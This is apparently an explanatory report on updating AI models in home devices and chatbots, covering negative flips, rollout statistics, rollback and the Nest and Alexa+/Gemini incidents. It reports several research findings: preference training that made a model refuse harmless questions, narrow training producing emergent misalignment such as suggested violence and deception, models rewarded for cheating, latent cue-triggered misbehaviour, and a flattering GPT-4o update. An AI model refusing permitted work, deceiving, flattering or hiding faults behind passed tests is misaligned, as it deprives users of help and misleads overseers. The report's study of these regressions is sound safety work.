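D measures the distance between the two models' outputs. With α = 1 and β = 5, the pull towards the old model is six times as strong on examples that the old model got right. When the same small image classifier was retrained, this method cut flips from 6.4% to about 2.4% of images and raised the error rate only from 30.3% to 30.5%. When a larger model replaced the classifier, flips fell from 4.9% to 2.9%, but the error rate rose from 25.9% to 26.5%, which lost some of the improvement that the update was meant to bring. When the new model also had to learn 500 new categories, flips fell only from about 8% to 7%. A vacuum cleaner that has to learn "cable" as a new type of object is closer to this last case.

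Ensembles reduced flips further. When Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and new classifiers with groups of 16, the flip rate dropped to 1.7%, because averaging cancels some of the random differences between training runs. But the device or server has to run 16 models for every answer, which Yan and colleagues considered impractical for large services. In Xie and colleagues' language tasks, a vote among five models cut the average flip rate from 4.3% to 1.9% when the old and new models were the same size. When the new model was larger, the vote cut the rate only from 4.6% to 3.6%, while distillation cut it to 2.9%.

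Weight interpolation costs much less. Schumann and colleagues start the new model's training from the old model's weights, then mix the two sets:

θ = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

Here θ is the full list of weights, and α runs from 0 (the new model) to 1 (the old one). The tests used requests to a virtual assistant, questions to a bank and news articles. Ordinary retraining with more examples of existing categories caused negative flips on about 3% of inputs in each set. Mixing the weights reduced this to 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same on two sets and fell from 86.2% to 85.5% on the banking questions, a difference within measurement uncertainty.

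The mixed model takes no longer to run than a single model, and the maker can adjust α after training, for instance if users complain about lost abilities. But when the researchers added a new category to the news articles, mixing did not reduce flips below the level of ordinary retraining. It also failed when the new model had not started from the old one's weights, because the mixtures of the two were inaccurate. Mixing may also bring back some of the fault the update was meant to correct, since it moves the model back towards the old version.

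Chatbots need a different method, because many requests have no single correct answer. Makers often use preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*FlipGuard*, 2024) found that such training can make a model refuse harmless questions it used to answer well. Their method detects examples on which the model is getting worse during training and pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour on those examples only.

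The researchers tested FlipGuard with DPO, a common form of preference training, and counted a negative flip whenever a judge rated the earlier model's answer higher. On a broad set of requests, with the language model Llama 3 70B as the judge, FlipGuard reduced negative flips from 24.1% to 20.6% and raised the share of answers that improved from 37.6% to 43.8%. But these rates depend heavily on the judge. For the same model without FlipGuard, the negative flip rate was 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 55.9% with a separate scoring model.

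The same training also damaged an ability it did not target. The model's GSM8K score fell from 39.9% before DPO to 5.5% after. FlipGuard brought the score back to only 24.7%. It also lowered the model's reasoning score on another test, although most other scores on that test improved. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the constraint may make the model less flexible on problems that need varied answers.

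### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

A patch is often a small amount of training on one topic. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) showed that the effects of such narrow training can spread widely when they trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure program code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it with incorrect advice, with training that rewarded models for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which each example looked innocent.

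Some evidence suggests that shared weights play a part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the numbers inside models before and after narrow training. The changes for training and test questions overlapped to a moderate or high degree, so the training had moved the models' processing in similar directions for both. This does not settle why the behaviour changed. Researchers still disagree about whether the training strengthens a harmful "persona" already present in the model, teaches it about the intent behind the data, or has some other effect.

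Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour they calculated:

Δ = (r_new − r_old) / (1 − r_old)

The two values of r are the rates of bad behaviour after and before training. If deceptive answers rise from 50% to 75%, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has risen halfway from 50% to 100%.

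The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training method may have left much of the model unchanged. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

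For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. This is the study's most reassuring result for a maker preparing a patch, because it suggests that narrow training on sound examples does not cause the effect. The risk comes from corrective data with an unnoticed flaw, such as subtly wrong advice.

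A short test may not reveal the damage. Most earlier studies used a small set of questions, often the eight from Betley and colleagues. In the new study, the models trained on insecure code averaged no misaligned answers to those eight questions, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also describe work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models repaired with common remedies passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues, which would be a latent fault in a home product.

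Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust the phenomenon is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they reproduced it but found that it depended strongly on superficial features of the training data. They also examined reports that a little training on good examples quickly reverses the damage, and found that most of the apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A maker that retrains a misbehaving model could likewise credit its patch with an improvement that only reflects a change in answer length.

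### Choosing where to patch

A change to a model's weights can affect many of its behaviours, so a maker may prefer to leave the weights alone. The main alternatives are to change the model's instructions, put a filter around it, or add a hand-written rule that overrides it.

| Place | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Slowest: training and broad tests, then delivery | All inputs, including cases the maker did not list | Negative flips on any input, and sometimes broad changes in behaviour |
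| Instructions | Minutes for a hosted chatbot | Every conversation, but the model may not follow them every time | Changes in answers to unrelated requests |
| Filters | Fast for a new threshold, slower if the filter needs retraining | Only the inputs and outputs the filter screens | Blocked or diverted requests that were harmless |
| Hand-written rules | As fast as the product's ordinary code updates | Only the conditions that engineers foresaw | Wrong actions when the condition is too broad or conflicts with another rule |

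This comparison rests mostly on how each method works, since nearly all research on negative flips concerns changes to weights. Sheng and Lu list changes to system prompts for future study. Instructions can also cause regressions, as happened when Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's answers. The model processes its instructions together with every request, so an instruction about length can affect the quality of the code it writes. Instructions are therefore useful mainly as a quick first step, which is how OpenAI used them to reduce GPT-4o's flattery.

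Makers still need to count flips when they make a repair outside the model. Many chatbots and assistants use a retriever, a program that finds relevant documents for the model to read. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the searches that worked with an old retriever but fail with its replacement. A maker could update the retriever to correct one outdated answer and lose good documents for other questions, even though the model's weights stay the same.

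A filter blocks some of the model's answers and leaves the rest unchanged, so its side effects are easier to count. Suppose a filter screens the voice assistant from the earlier example, which gets 920,000 of a million daily requests right. If it blocks 40% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, it stops 32,000 mistakes but also breaks 9,200 requests that used to work. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that can block a model's answer and sets its threshold according to how many originally correct answers it would lose. Such a filter can prevent a wrong answer but cannot supply the right one. That may be acceptable in a chatbot, but a thermostat needs a temperature setting even when the filter blocks the model's choice.

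A hand-written rule can change a system's behaviour in one situation without changing it elsewhere. For example, a rule that turns on the heating below 5 °C protects a house even when the learned model wrongly classifies it as unoccupied, and it doesn't affect the model's decisions above that temperature. Engineers can test the rule at 4.9 °C and 5.1 °C and know what it will do in between. But it doesn't help a family whose living room is at 12 °C, and it could switch on a boiler that the owner had turned off for repairs. Adding exceptions for cases like these makes the rules harder to test, because each new rule can conflict with the others.

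For the vacuum cleaner, the maker might first add a rule that keeps the robot away from anything thin and dark, while it trains a better model. The robot would leave some floor uncleaned, but its ability to recognise other objects would not change. The rule would need an exception for the charging dock. When the new model is ready, the maker would have to test it both with and without the rule, since the rule could keep the robot away from cables even if the model still failed to recognise them.

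## How much can testing and staged rollout show before everyone has the fix?

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's maker has trained a model that avoids cables and wants to know what else has changed. Its checks range from tests that take minutes and involve no household to a partial release that takes weeks and puts real floors at risk. A clean result from any of them shows only that a fault is probably rarer than a certain rate, which depends on how much the maker has observed.

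### Checks before the new software acts in a home

A fixed regression suite is a stored set of inputs with known answers that engineers use to test every new version. For the vacuum cleaner, it might contain 10,000 labelled photographs of docks, rugs and stairs, and running it would take minutes or hours. It can reveal negative flips on the kinds of object that engineers thought to include.

Engineers can release an ordinary program when every test passes. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about building Microsoft's Azure Copilot assistant, Burns (2025) explained that new models and prompts rarely give such a clear result. Most updates cause some negative flips, where the new version fails a case the old one passed, so the maker has to judge whether the overall difference is a real decline or chance.

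In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from 1947 for this purpose. They run both versions on the same questions and set aside every question that both got right or both got wrong. Of the rest, b is the number that only the old version got right (the negative flips), and c is the number that only the new version got right. If the two versions are equally accurate, each remaining question is equally likely to count toward b or c, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

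Suppose a voice assistant gets about half of 10,000 difficult requests right, and an update breaks 530 answers and fixes 470. A fair coin gives 530 or more heads in 1,000 tosses only about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of a decline. Comparing the two accuracy figures as though they came from separate sets of requests would have put the probability of a drop this large by chance at about 20%. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, the coin-toss method detected accuracy drops as small as 0.3%.

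The method tests for an imbalance between losses and gains because answers can change even when nobody has altered the model. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and that can change a word in the answer. Kübler and colleagues point out that this happens even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory always give the same answer.

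But the method counts all losses equally. If an update fixes 500 trivia questions and breaks 500 requests to switch off the oven, b equals c and the test detects no difference. TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* (2025), a report from the conference where Burns spoke, quotes Niall Murphy, who co-wrote Google's book on reliability engineering. He suggests keeping a separate set of tests that every new version must pass.

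The Azure Copilot team used language models to write tens of thousands of test cases and to grade the answers. An audience member asked what would stop a model from approving bad answers, or from writing only tests it could pass. Burns replied that models have no motive to write bad tests, and Murphy disagreed. Even without a motive, a model can judge poorly. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so a model may approve wrong answers that it would have given itself. Burns and Murphy both wanted people to judge some of the answers too.

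In a replay, engineers run the new software on recordings from real homes, including past incidents. Computers can usually do this faster than real time, so they may get through months of recordings in a night. The recordings include real clutter and bad lighting, but they stay the same even when the new software would have moved the robot differently. If the old model steered left around a chair and the new one would have steered right, the recording doesn't show what the robot would have seen on the right. Replay is therefore a good test of whether the model recognises a cable, but a weaker test of where the robot would end up.

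A simulator calculates what would happen after each action, so it can show what the robot would encounter if it turned right. Engineers can also simulate conditions that are rare or out of season, such as a power cut during a restart or a frosty night in June, and repeat them thousands of times overnight. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. If they assumed that a thermostat's clock never jumps, no number of runs will reveal a fault that appears when the clocks change.

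Expert trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a robot that startles people by starting up behind them. But small trials are unlikely to catch rare faults. Ten testers who each use the robot for two weeks provide 140 home-days (one home-day is one home using the robot for one day). If a fault occurs once in 100,000 home-days, they have about a 0.14% chance of encountering it.

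Testers may also run different software from the customers. While Anthropic was investigating the idle-session bug in Claude Code, an unrelated change in how the product displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions. The company has since promised that more staff will use exactly the version that customers have.

Shadow mode tests the new model in thousands of real homes under current conditions, usually for days or weeks, while the old model stays in control. It shares replay's main weakness, because what the sensors record still depends on the old model's choices. Users also never see a chatbot's shadow answers, so they can't complain about them. Each device needs enough memory and processing power to run both models, and the extra load may make the new one look slower than it is.

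Shadow mode also shows where the two models disagree, but not which one is right. The voice assistant update in the earlier example fixed 50,000 requests a day and broke 30,000, so in shadow mode its maker would find at least 80,000 differing answers daily. People could judge a random 1,000 of these and estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share the update broke. The maker would then know whether the update helps on balance, but might miss a serious new error that affects only a few requests.

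The new software first acts in the canary group. Companies often run this stage as an experiment, with one random group of users on the new version and another on the old one. Both groups have the same weather and the same news, so a difference between them probably comes from the update. The comparison matters most when the evidence is people's opinions. Burns's team found that an outage anywhere in Microsoft's cloud service lowered Copilot's ratings, apparently because people were in a worse mood. A team testing an update during an outage without a comparison group might blame the new version for the drop.

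Wider rollout stages include more combinations of hardware, settings and network quality. Sanghi describes a common pattern in vehicles, where a change gives correct results but takes slightly more processing time, so vehicles with one particular configuration begin to drop data or restart. These failures look random across a whole fleet, but in a small group whose configurations the maker has recorded, engineers can find the pattern while the rollout is still easy to pause.

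### What a clean canary group proves

Suppose the canary group runs the new software for n home-days without a failure. If the true failure rate is p per home-day, and home-days are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound on p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication in a particular operation, when n is above 30.

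After 300,000 home-days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 100,000 home-days. At that rate, a single household would have a failure about once in 270 years, but 10 million homes would have 100 failures a day.

We can use the same reasoning to work out how large a canary group needs to be. The probability of at least one failure in n home-days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. The table shows how long it takes to accumulate that many home-days.

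| Homes with the update | One failure in 1,000 home-days | One in 100,000 | One in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 days | 300 days | 82 years |
| 100,000 | 43 minutes | 3 days | 300 days |
| 10 million | 26 seconds | 43 minutes | 3 days |

A canary group of 1,000 homes is large enough to reveal faults that most owners would meet within a few years, but not rarer ones. If a fault occurs once in 10 million home-days, even a group of 100,000 homes would probably need months to reveal it, while a full release to 10 million homes would cause about one failure a day. That rate matters if the fault stops a smoke alarm from sounding, though it may not if a vacuum cleaner misses its dock.

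*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so showing the same for them would take 3.9 million miles, or two months for the same fleet.

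These are minimum figures, because they assume a perfect record. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive over 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For the same chance of demonstrating a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Safety becomes harder to measure as the cars get safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulation and other methods.

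Larger fleets shorten the wait. A fleet of 3,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in five months. But the calculation applies to one version of the software. If the maker updates it every month, it must restart the count or explain why miles driven by earlier versions still count. Much of the evidence therefore arrives after release. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving company, propose improvements to safety assessments based on cars already in service. They point out that public crash data in the United States lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

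A maker can also make a mistake by treating the upper bound as an estimate. Suppose a known fault affects one in 150,000 home-days, and the patch has run for 300,000 home-days without trouble. The patch's upper bound is one in 100,000, which looks worse than the fault, so a cautious maker might keep the old software even though the patch's true failure rate is probably well below that bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such bounds in later decisions can backfire. It recommends combining the new observations with existing knowledge, which for a maker might include how often its earlier updates failed, and then considering the full range of plausible rates.

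### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that home-days are independent and interchangeable, that canary homes resemble the rest, and that the maker hears of every failure. The first assumption can be badly wrong when homes share a trigger. In the second thermostat fleet described earlier, a shared fault occurs on one day in a thousand and stops 1% of the thermostats. That averages one failure per 100,000 home-days, so according to the formula a canary group of 100,000 homes has a 95% chance of revealing the fault within three days. The true chance is 0.3%, because a bad day has to fall within those three days. Adding homes would not raise that chance, and the maker would have to wait about eight years for it to reach 95%.

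Faults that take time to appear are a problem even without a shared trigger. The formula treats 1,000 homes for 300 days and 100,000 homes for three days as equal evidence. But if an error log slowly fills a device's memory and stops it after ten days, only the smaller, longer trial will reveal the fault. The Nest thermostat fault of January 2016 took about two weeks to appear, so a three-day trial of any size would have missed it. Anthropic promised to add soak periods, which are minimum waiting times between stages, for any change to Claude Code that could make it less capable.

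Waiting two weeks in June doesn't show how a thermostat update will work in frost. The maker could include homes in the southern hemisphere or put some devices in a cold chamber, but either would be a much smaller test than a winter in millions of homes. If an urgent heating patch is released in summer, the maker may have to rely mainly on simulation to test it in cold weather, the condition that matters most.

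Volunteers can also make a canary group unrepresentative, because people who sign up for early updates may own newer devices and have better internet connections. Suppose a patch disables every thermostat connected to an old type of boiler, found in 2% of all homes but only 0.1% of volunteers' homes. A random group of 1,000 homes would include about 20 of these boilers. A group of 1,000 volunteers would have a 37% chance of including none, and then even a year-long test would not reveal the fault. Employees have a similar drawback, although Microsoft could test Azure Copilot on about 100,000 of them. A maker can reduce the problem by choosing canary homes at random within each type of hardware, region and home network.

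Some harms never reach the maker's records. The ride-hailing company Uber checks new features in its apps by counting crashes, freezes and user actions such as signing in or requesting a trip. Similar measures would miss the fault in the thermostat model described earlier, which turns the heating down in an occupied house. When Android's emergency shortcut caused accidental calls, the harm showed up in police control rooms. Recorded measures can also mislead, as when OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update looked positive because users seemed to like it.

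A device disabled by an update may not report anything. If the maker calculates the failure rate only from devices that send reports, an update that permanently disables 2% of devices could appear to have no failures. The maker should start from the list of devices that were due to receive the update and treat any that don't report as possible failures.

Engineers may see many faulty chatbot answers and still not recognise a fault. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse in August and September 2025. The bugs reached users despite the company's usual checks, which included benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups. One bug, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs.

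A random sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have included some of these. But a slightly worse answer doesn't look like a failure, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations did not detect the problems users were noticing. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service.

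The test set may be misleading if engineers built it from the incidents that prompted the patch. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's maker collects 200 photographs of cables that robots drove over, trains the new model on them and then tests it on the same 200. If it passes every time, the rule of three appears to limit the failure rate to 1.5%. But the model may have learned those particular cables and carpets, so the result is weak evidence of how it will perform in other homes. The engineers should set some incidents aside before training, splitting them by home because two photographs of one living room are nearly the same test. Even these reserved cases lose their value if engineers keep adjusting the patch until it passes them.

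### Automatic stop rules

A canary group protects other homes only if a person or program stops the rollout in time. The health gates described earlier are rules for stopping it, with limits set in advance. Sanghi adds that the company should decide beforehand who has the authority to pause a rollout, or people will have to settle that during the incident.

The difficulty is that devices also fail for reasons unrelated to the update. Suppose a canary group of 100,000 thermostats normally has one failure a day, and a bad update would raise this to two. The maker could stop the rollout whenever the number of failures in one day reaches a chosen limit:

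| Failures in one day that stop the rollout | Average wait before a false alarm | Average wait before catching the bad update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 days | 3 days |
| 4 | 53 days | 7 days |
| 5 | 273 days | 19 days |

A low daily limit catches the fault quickly but repeatedly interrupts good updates, including urgent corrections, while a high limit rarely interrupts anything but leaves the bad update in place for weeks. Adding up the counts from several days works better. If the maker stops when the nine-day total reaches 15, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching the bad update. Checking each day separately against a limit of four would catch the bad update about as often over nine days, but would have a 16% chance of a false alarm.

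Engineers tend to check results early and often, because they don't want to wait nine days if the damage is obvious on the second. With standard statistical tests, this causes extra false alarms. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will do so about 19% of the time if engineers apply it ten times as the data accumulate. Watching many measures also causes extra false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, about 64% of healthy updates would trigger at least one alarm.

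Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how Netflix dealt with repeated looks. They use a sequential test, which allows for the possibility of stopping at any moment. The test estimates the share of measurements that fall below any given value, such as the share of videos that start within two seconds, and puts a margin of error ε around it. For n measurements and a false alarm limit of α, the margins are:

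one look: ε = √[ln(2/α) / 2n]

any number of looks: ε = 0.85 √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

With 10,000 measurements and a 5% limit, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one look and 2.8 for any number of looks. Engineers who look whenever they like therefore need about four times as much data for the same precision, but they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In one Netflix trial, the rule took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented some devices from playing videos. In another, it took about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in video start times. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer.

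Netflix can work this fast because its users start videos all the time. A thermostat might restart once a month, so the same test could take weeks. Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that their method for counting events assumes a steady rate, which is less realistic in a long trial because people's habits change over the day and week.

Their method compares whole distributions because averages can hide serious harm. If a thermostat update makes 99 homes warm up one minute faster and one home warm up 99 minutes slower, the average does not change. A rule based on averages would let the update through, but comparing the slowest homes could stop it if the test included enough homes.

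Stop rules can also determine when to speed up a rollout. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that continuously monitors an update and automatically controls when it moves to a larger group. Uber says the system doubled the speed of rollouts. To be 90% confident that an update had not changed one of its measures by more than 3%, the company needed data from about 18,000 users. The number of users needed rises with the square of the precision, so ruling out a change of more than 0.3% would take about 1.8 million users.

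Some evidence suggests that caution can do more harm than good. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) used 13 sequences of data to study models that become less accurate as the world changes. Every retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary test before it replaced the old one. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary test, and with it the possibility of rollback, gave better overall results on 11 of the 13 sequences. This is probably because the test kept an outdated model in use for longer, especially since the correct answers needed to judge the new one arrived late.

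At higher retraining costs, the full system beat three simpler policies on four of the sequences. The researchers had predicted it would never do meaningfully worse than the alternatives, and they report that this prediction failed. Their scoring treated all of the system's errors as equally serious. That suits a film recommendation service better than it suits a heating system, where a canary test is valuable mainly because it may prevent one very serious mistake.

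### When rollback fails

Many staged rollouts depend on the maker's ability to restore the old version if a stop rule triggers. Rollback is useful because engineers can do it before they understand the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce one of its 2025 bugs on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution.

If an update changes stored data, the old version may no longer work. Suppose a thermostat update converts the household's heating schedule into a new format. After a rollback, the old software may be unable to read the schedule, or may misread it and heat the house at the wrong hours. The maker can avoid this by having the new version store the schedule in both formats until the maker is sure it won't need to roll back. Products with several processors are harder to roll back, because all the processors may have to return to matching versions together. Sanghi recommends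 practising rollbacks in advance, and notes that some faults are easier to fix with a further update than by rolling back.

Security checks can also block a rollback. Many devices reject any package older than the installed version, so that an attacker can't reinstall software with a known weakness. To roll back such a device, its maker may have to sign the old software again under a new version number. If the faulty update was a security fix, attackers may by then have studied it and learned how to exploit the old version.

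A rollback cannot reach a device that no longer starts or connects, as the owners of crashed Windows computers found in July 2024. A second copy of the software helps only if the device can detect that the first has failed. If a thermostat starts normally and then loses its network connection, its health check may mark the update as successful, and the maker cannot send a correction.

Old software may also be as vulnerable as new software to the cause of a problem. Sadeghian and colleagues consider a model that has retrained itself on corrupted data, perhaps from a failing sensor. Restoring the earlier model helps for a while, but the next automatic retraining could use the same bad data. Their system therefore blocks retraining after such a rollback until the data look normal again or a long time limit expires.

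Rollback can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a pipe that froze overnight or a message that an assistant sent to the wrong person. A thermostat maker that notices a heating fault within an hour may prevent nearly all of the damage, because houses cool slowly. But a fault in a car's steering software may injure someone the first time it occurs, before the maker has any failure data that could trigger a stop rule.

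## What has gone wrong with updates to devices in the home?

In January 2016, during a cold spell across much of the United States, some Nest thermostats ran down their batteries and switched off. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold* reprints the account of Nick Bilton, a New York Times columnist. He had set his thermostat to 70 °F (21 °C) overnight, but when his baby's crying woke him at 4 a.m., the thermostat was off and the baby's room was at 64 °F (18 °C). Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder, told him that a software update in December had introduced a bug that "didn't show up for about two weeks".

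Other thermostats dropped off the home network or became very slow, according to eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016). Nest said the fault affected a "small percentage" of users but, as Fine Homebuilding (2016) noted, did not say how many.

A thermostat with a flat battery also can't download a correction or go back to its old software until somebody recharges it. Nest published a nine-step procedure in which the owner had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it from a USB cable for 15 minutes, put it back, press a series of buttons and then charge it again for at least an hour. Nest offered to send an electrician to anyone who couldn't manage this. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* pointed out that people who were away from home couldn't restart the device through the app. The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after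 software update cockup* reported that some owners complained the procedure didn't work.

### Which version was at fault?

News reports disagree. 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) blamed "version 5.1.3 or later". eWeek and The Register named 5.1.3, which The Register dated to December. IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* blamed a December release of version 4.0. The release dates are in Google's *Learn about Nest thermostat software update history*:

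| Version | Release date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3 | 17 November 2015 | New heating control software (listed in an older copy of the log) |
| 5.1.5 | 10 December 2015 | Fixes for early heating, some boilers and connections |
| 5.1.6 | 11 January 2016 | Bug fixes |
| 5.1.7 | 21 January 2016 | Further improvement for slow or unresponsive thermostats |
| 5.1.8 | 3 February 2016 | Bug fixes and performance improvements |

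Version 4.0 came out in November 2013, so it can't have been the December update. The faulty version was most likely 5.1.3. Nest began releasing it in November, but Google warns that an update may take a few weeks to reach every thermostat, so some homes may well have received it in December. The log doesn't show which version was faulty, though, and the bug could instead have been in 5.1.5, the only new version released that December.

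An older copy of Google's log shows that Nest released 5.1.5 in stages, first to European thermostats and a limited number in the United States and Canada, then to all the others in January. If the bug was in 5.1.3, the staged release came too late, because the bug was already in people's homes. If it was in 5.1.5, the first group had the update for at least three weeks before the general release. The bug took two weeks to appear, so Nest must have missed the signs or not connected them with the update.

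Version 5.1.3 also contained a new thermal model, the part of the software that represents how a house heats up. Rogers said only that the December update had introduced a bug. IBTimes UK reported that Nest also mentioned incompatible boilers and old air filters as possible causes. None of these reports identifies the faulty part of the software, which may have been the thermal model or ordinary code.

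### What did the 99.5% fix mean?

Nest publicly acknowledged the battery problem on 9 January and released version 5.1.6 two days later. By 14 January it claimed to have fixed the fault for 99.5% of customers. NDTV's reprint gives this as a share of Nest's customers, but Engadget gives it as a share of those affected.

The 99.5% figure is much less reassuring if it refers to all customers rather than only those affected. If the bug affected 1% of customers and Nest had repaired only half of their thermostats, 99.5% of all customers would have a working thermostat, but half of the people who had lost their heating would still be without it. If the figure referred to affected customers, only one in 200 of them would still be waiting for a repair.

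Nest's first fix was incomplete. On 18 January, eWeek quoted a Nest spokesman who expected the automatic update to help the "vast majority" of affected customers and promised more fixes in the coming weeks. Three days later, Nest released version 5.1.7 to address the same symptoms.

### New voice assistants, old commands

Amazon and Google have since made a much larger change by replacing their voice assistants with ones built on large language models. Amazon began releasing Alexa+ in March 2025, and Google followed with Gemini for Home that October. Both can do things their predecessors couldn't, but some users found that familiar commands stopped working.

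TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?* collected complaints from Reddit. One user's device could no longer set alarms or control the lights. Another user found that Gemini did something else when asked to run an automation, a group of actions started by one spoken phrase. A third asked whether the garage door was closed, and Gemini replied that no camera was available, although there was one. The old Google Assistant had answered that question without trouble, so this was a negative flip. Other users reported no problems.

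Google's own release notes confirm that many of the basics needed work. In the first half of 2026 Google reported these improvements, among others:

| Date | Change to Gemini for Home |
|---|---|
| 2 March | "Turn off all lights" affects only the current home, "turn off the kitchen" affects only lights, and spoken phrases start automations more reliably |
| 17 March | Recurring alarms and the snooze command work |
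| 13 April | Fewer false claims that a list or note does not exist |
| 28 April | Other commands interfere less with household routines |
| 5 May | Alarms no longer confuse a.m. and p.m. |
| 27 May | Fewer false claims that Gemini cannot play music or control lights |

The evidence on Alexa+ comes from one reviewer's home. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed*, Daniel Wroclawski found the new assistant much better overall. It understood his five-year-old son, whose pauses and repeated words the old Alexa couldn't handle, and it created a lighting routine from a spoken description. But for weeks it failed to recognise a motorised curtain he had already added to the app. Apple's Siri, which he considered much less intelligent, operated the same curtain flawlessly. Alexa+ also got both addresses wrong when he tried to order a ride.

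From this evidence we can tell which commands failed for some people, but not whether the new assistants fail more often than the old ones did. People whose alarms work have little reason to write about them on Reddit, and a fault that affects one home in a thousand would still produce thousands of complaints among millions of homes. Google's notes give figures for speed, such as everyday commands running up to 40% faster, but not for how often a command does what the user asked. Google also warns that it writes the notes with Gemini's help and that they may need correction.

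### Why might a better assistant fail at simple commands?

The likely explanation is how the two kinds of assistant work. An older assistant typically matches a request to a command on a fixed list, fills in blanks such as the room or the time, and passes the result to ordinary code. It fails on requests that aren't on the list, but a phrase that worked yesterday will usually work today.

A language model instead infers what the speaker probably wants and writes an instruction for the device. This let Wroclawski turn on the fan through Alexa+ by saying that the bathroom was damp. But the model has to choose the right action, device and value each time, and the earlier conversation can affect all three. One of Google's April fixes made Gemini better at distinguishing new commands from follow-ups.

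Small error rates add up over these choices. If a model gets each of the three right 99.5% of the time and the errors are independent, about 1.5% of commands will fail. A household that gives 20 commands a day would see a failure about every three days. That might be tolerable for music but not for a morning alarm. A maker could keep the older method for a short list of commands that people rely on and use the language model for everything else.

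Joining Gemini for Home was optional, which gave households some protection. But an owner who opts in switches the whole home, and Alexa+ likewise applies to every Echo device in the house, so a family can't easily try the new assistant in the kitchen while keeping the old one for the bedroom alarm. TechRadar advised readers to research the functions they depend on before switching, and mentioned no way of going back to Google Assistant. If a household can't go back, opting in is not much of a safeguard, because the household may discover a broken routine only after the switch.

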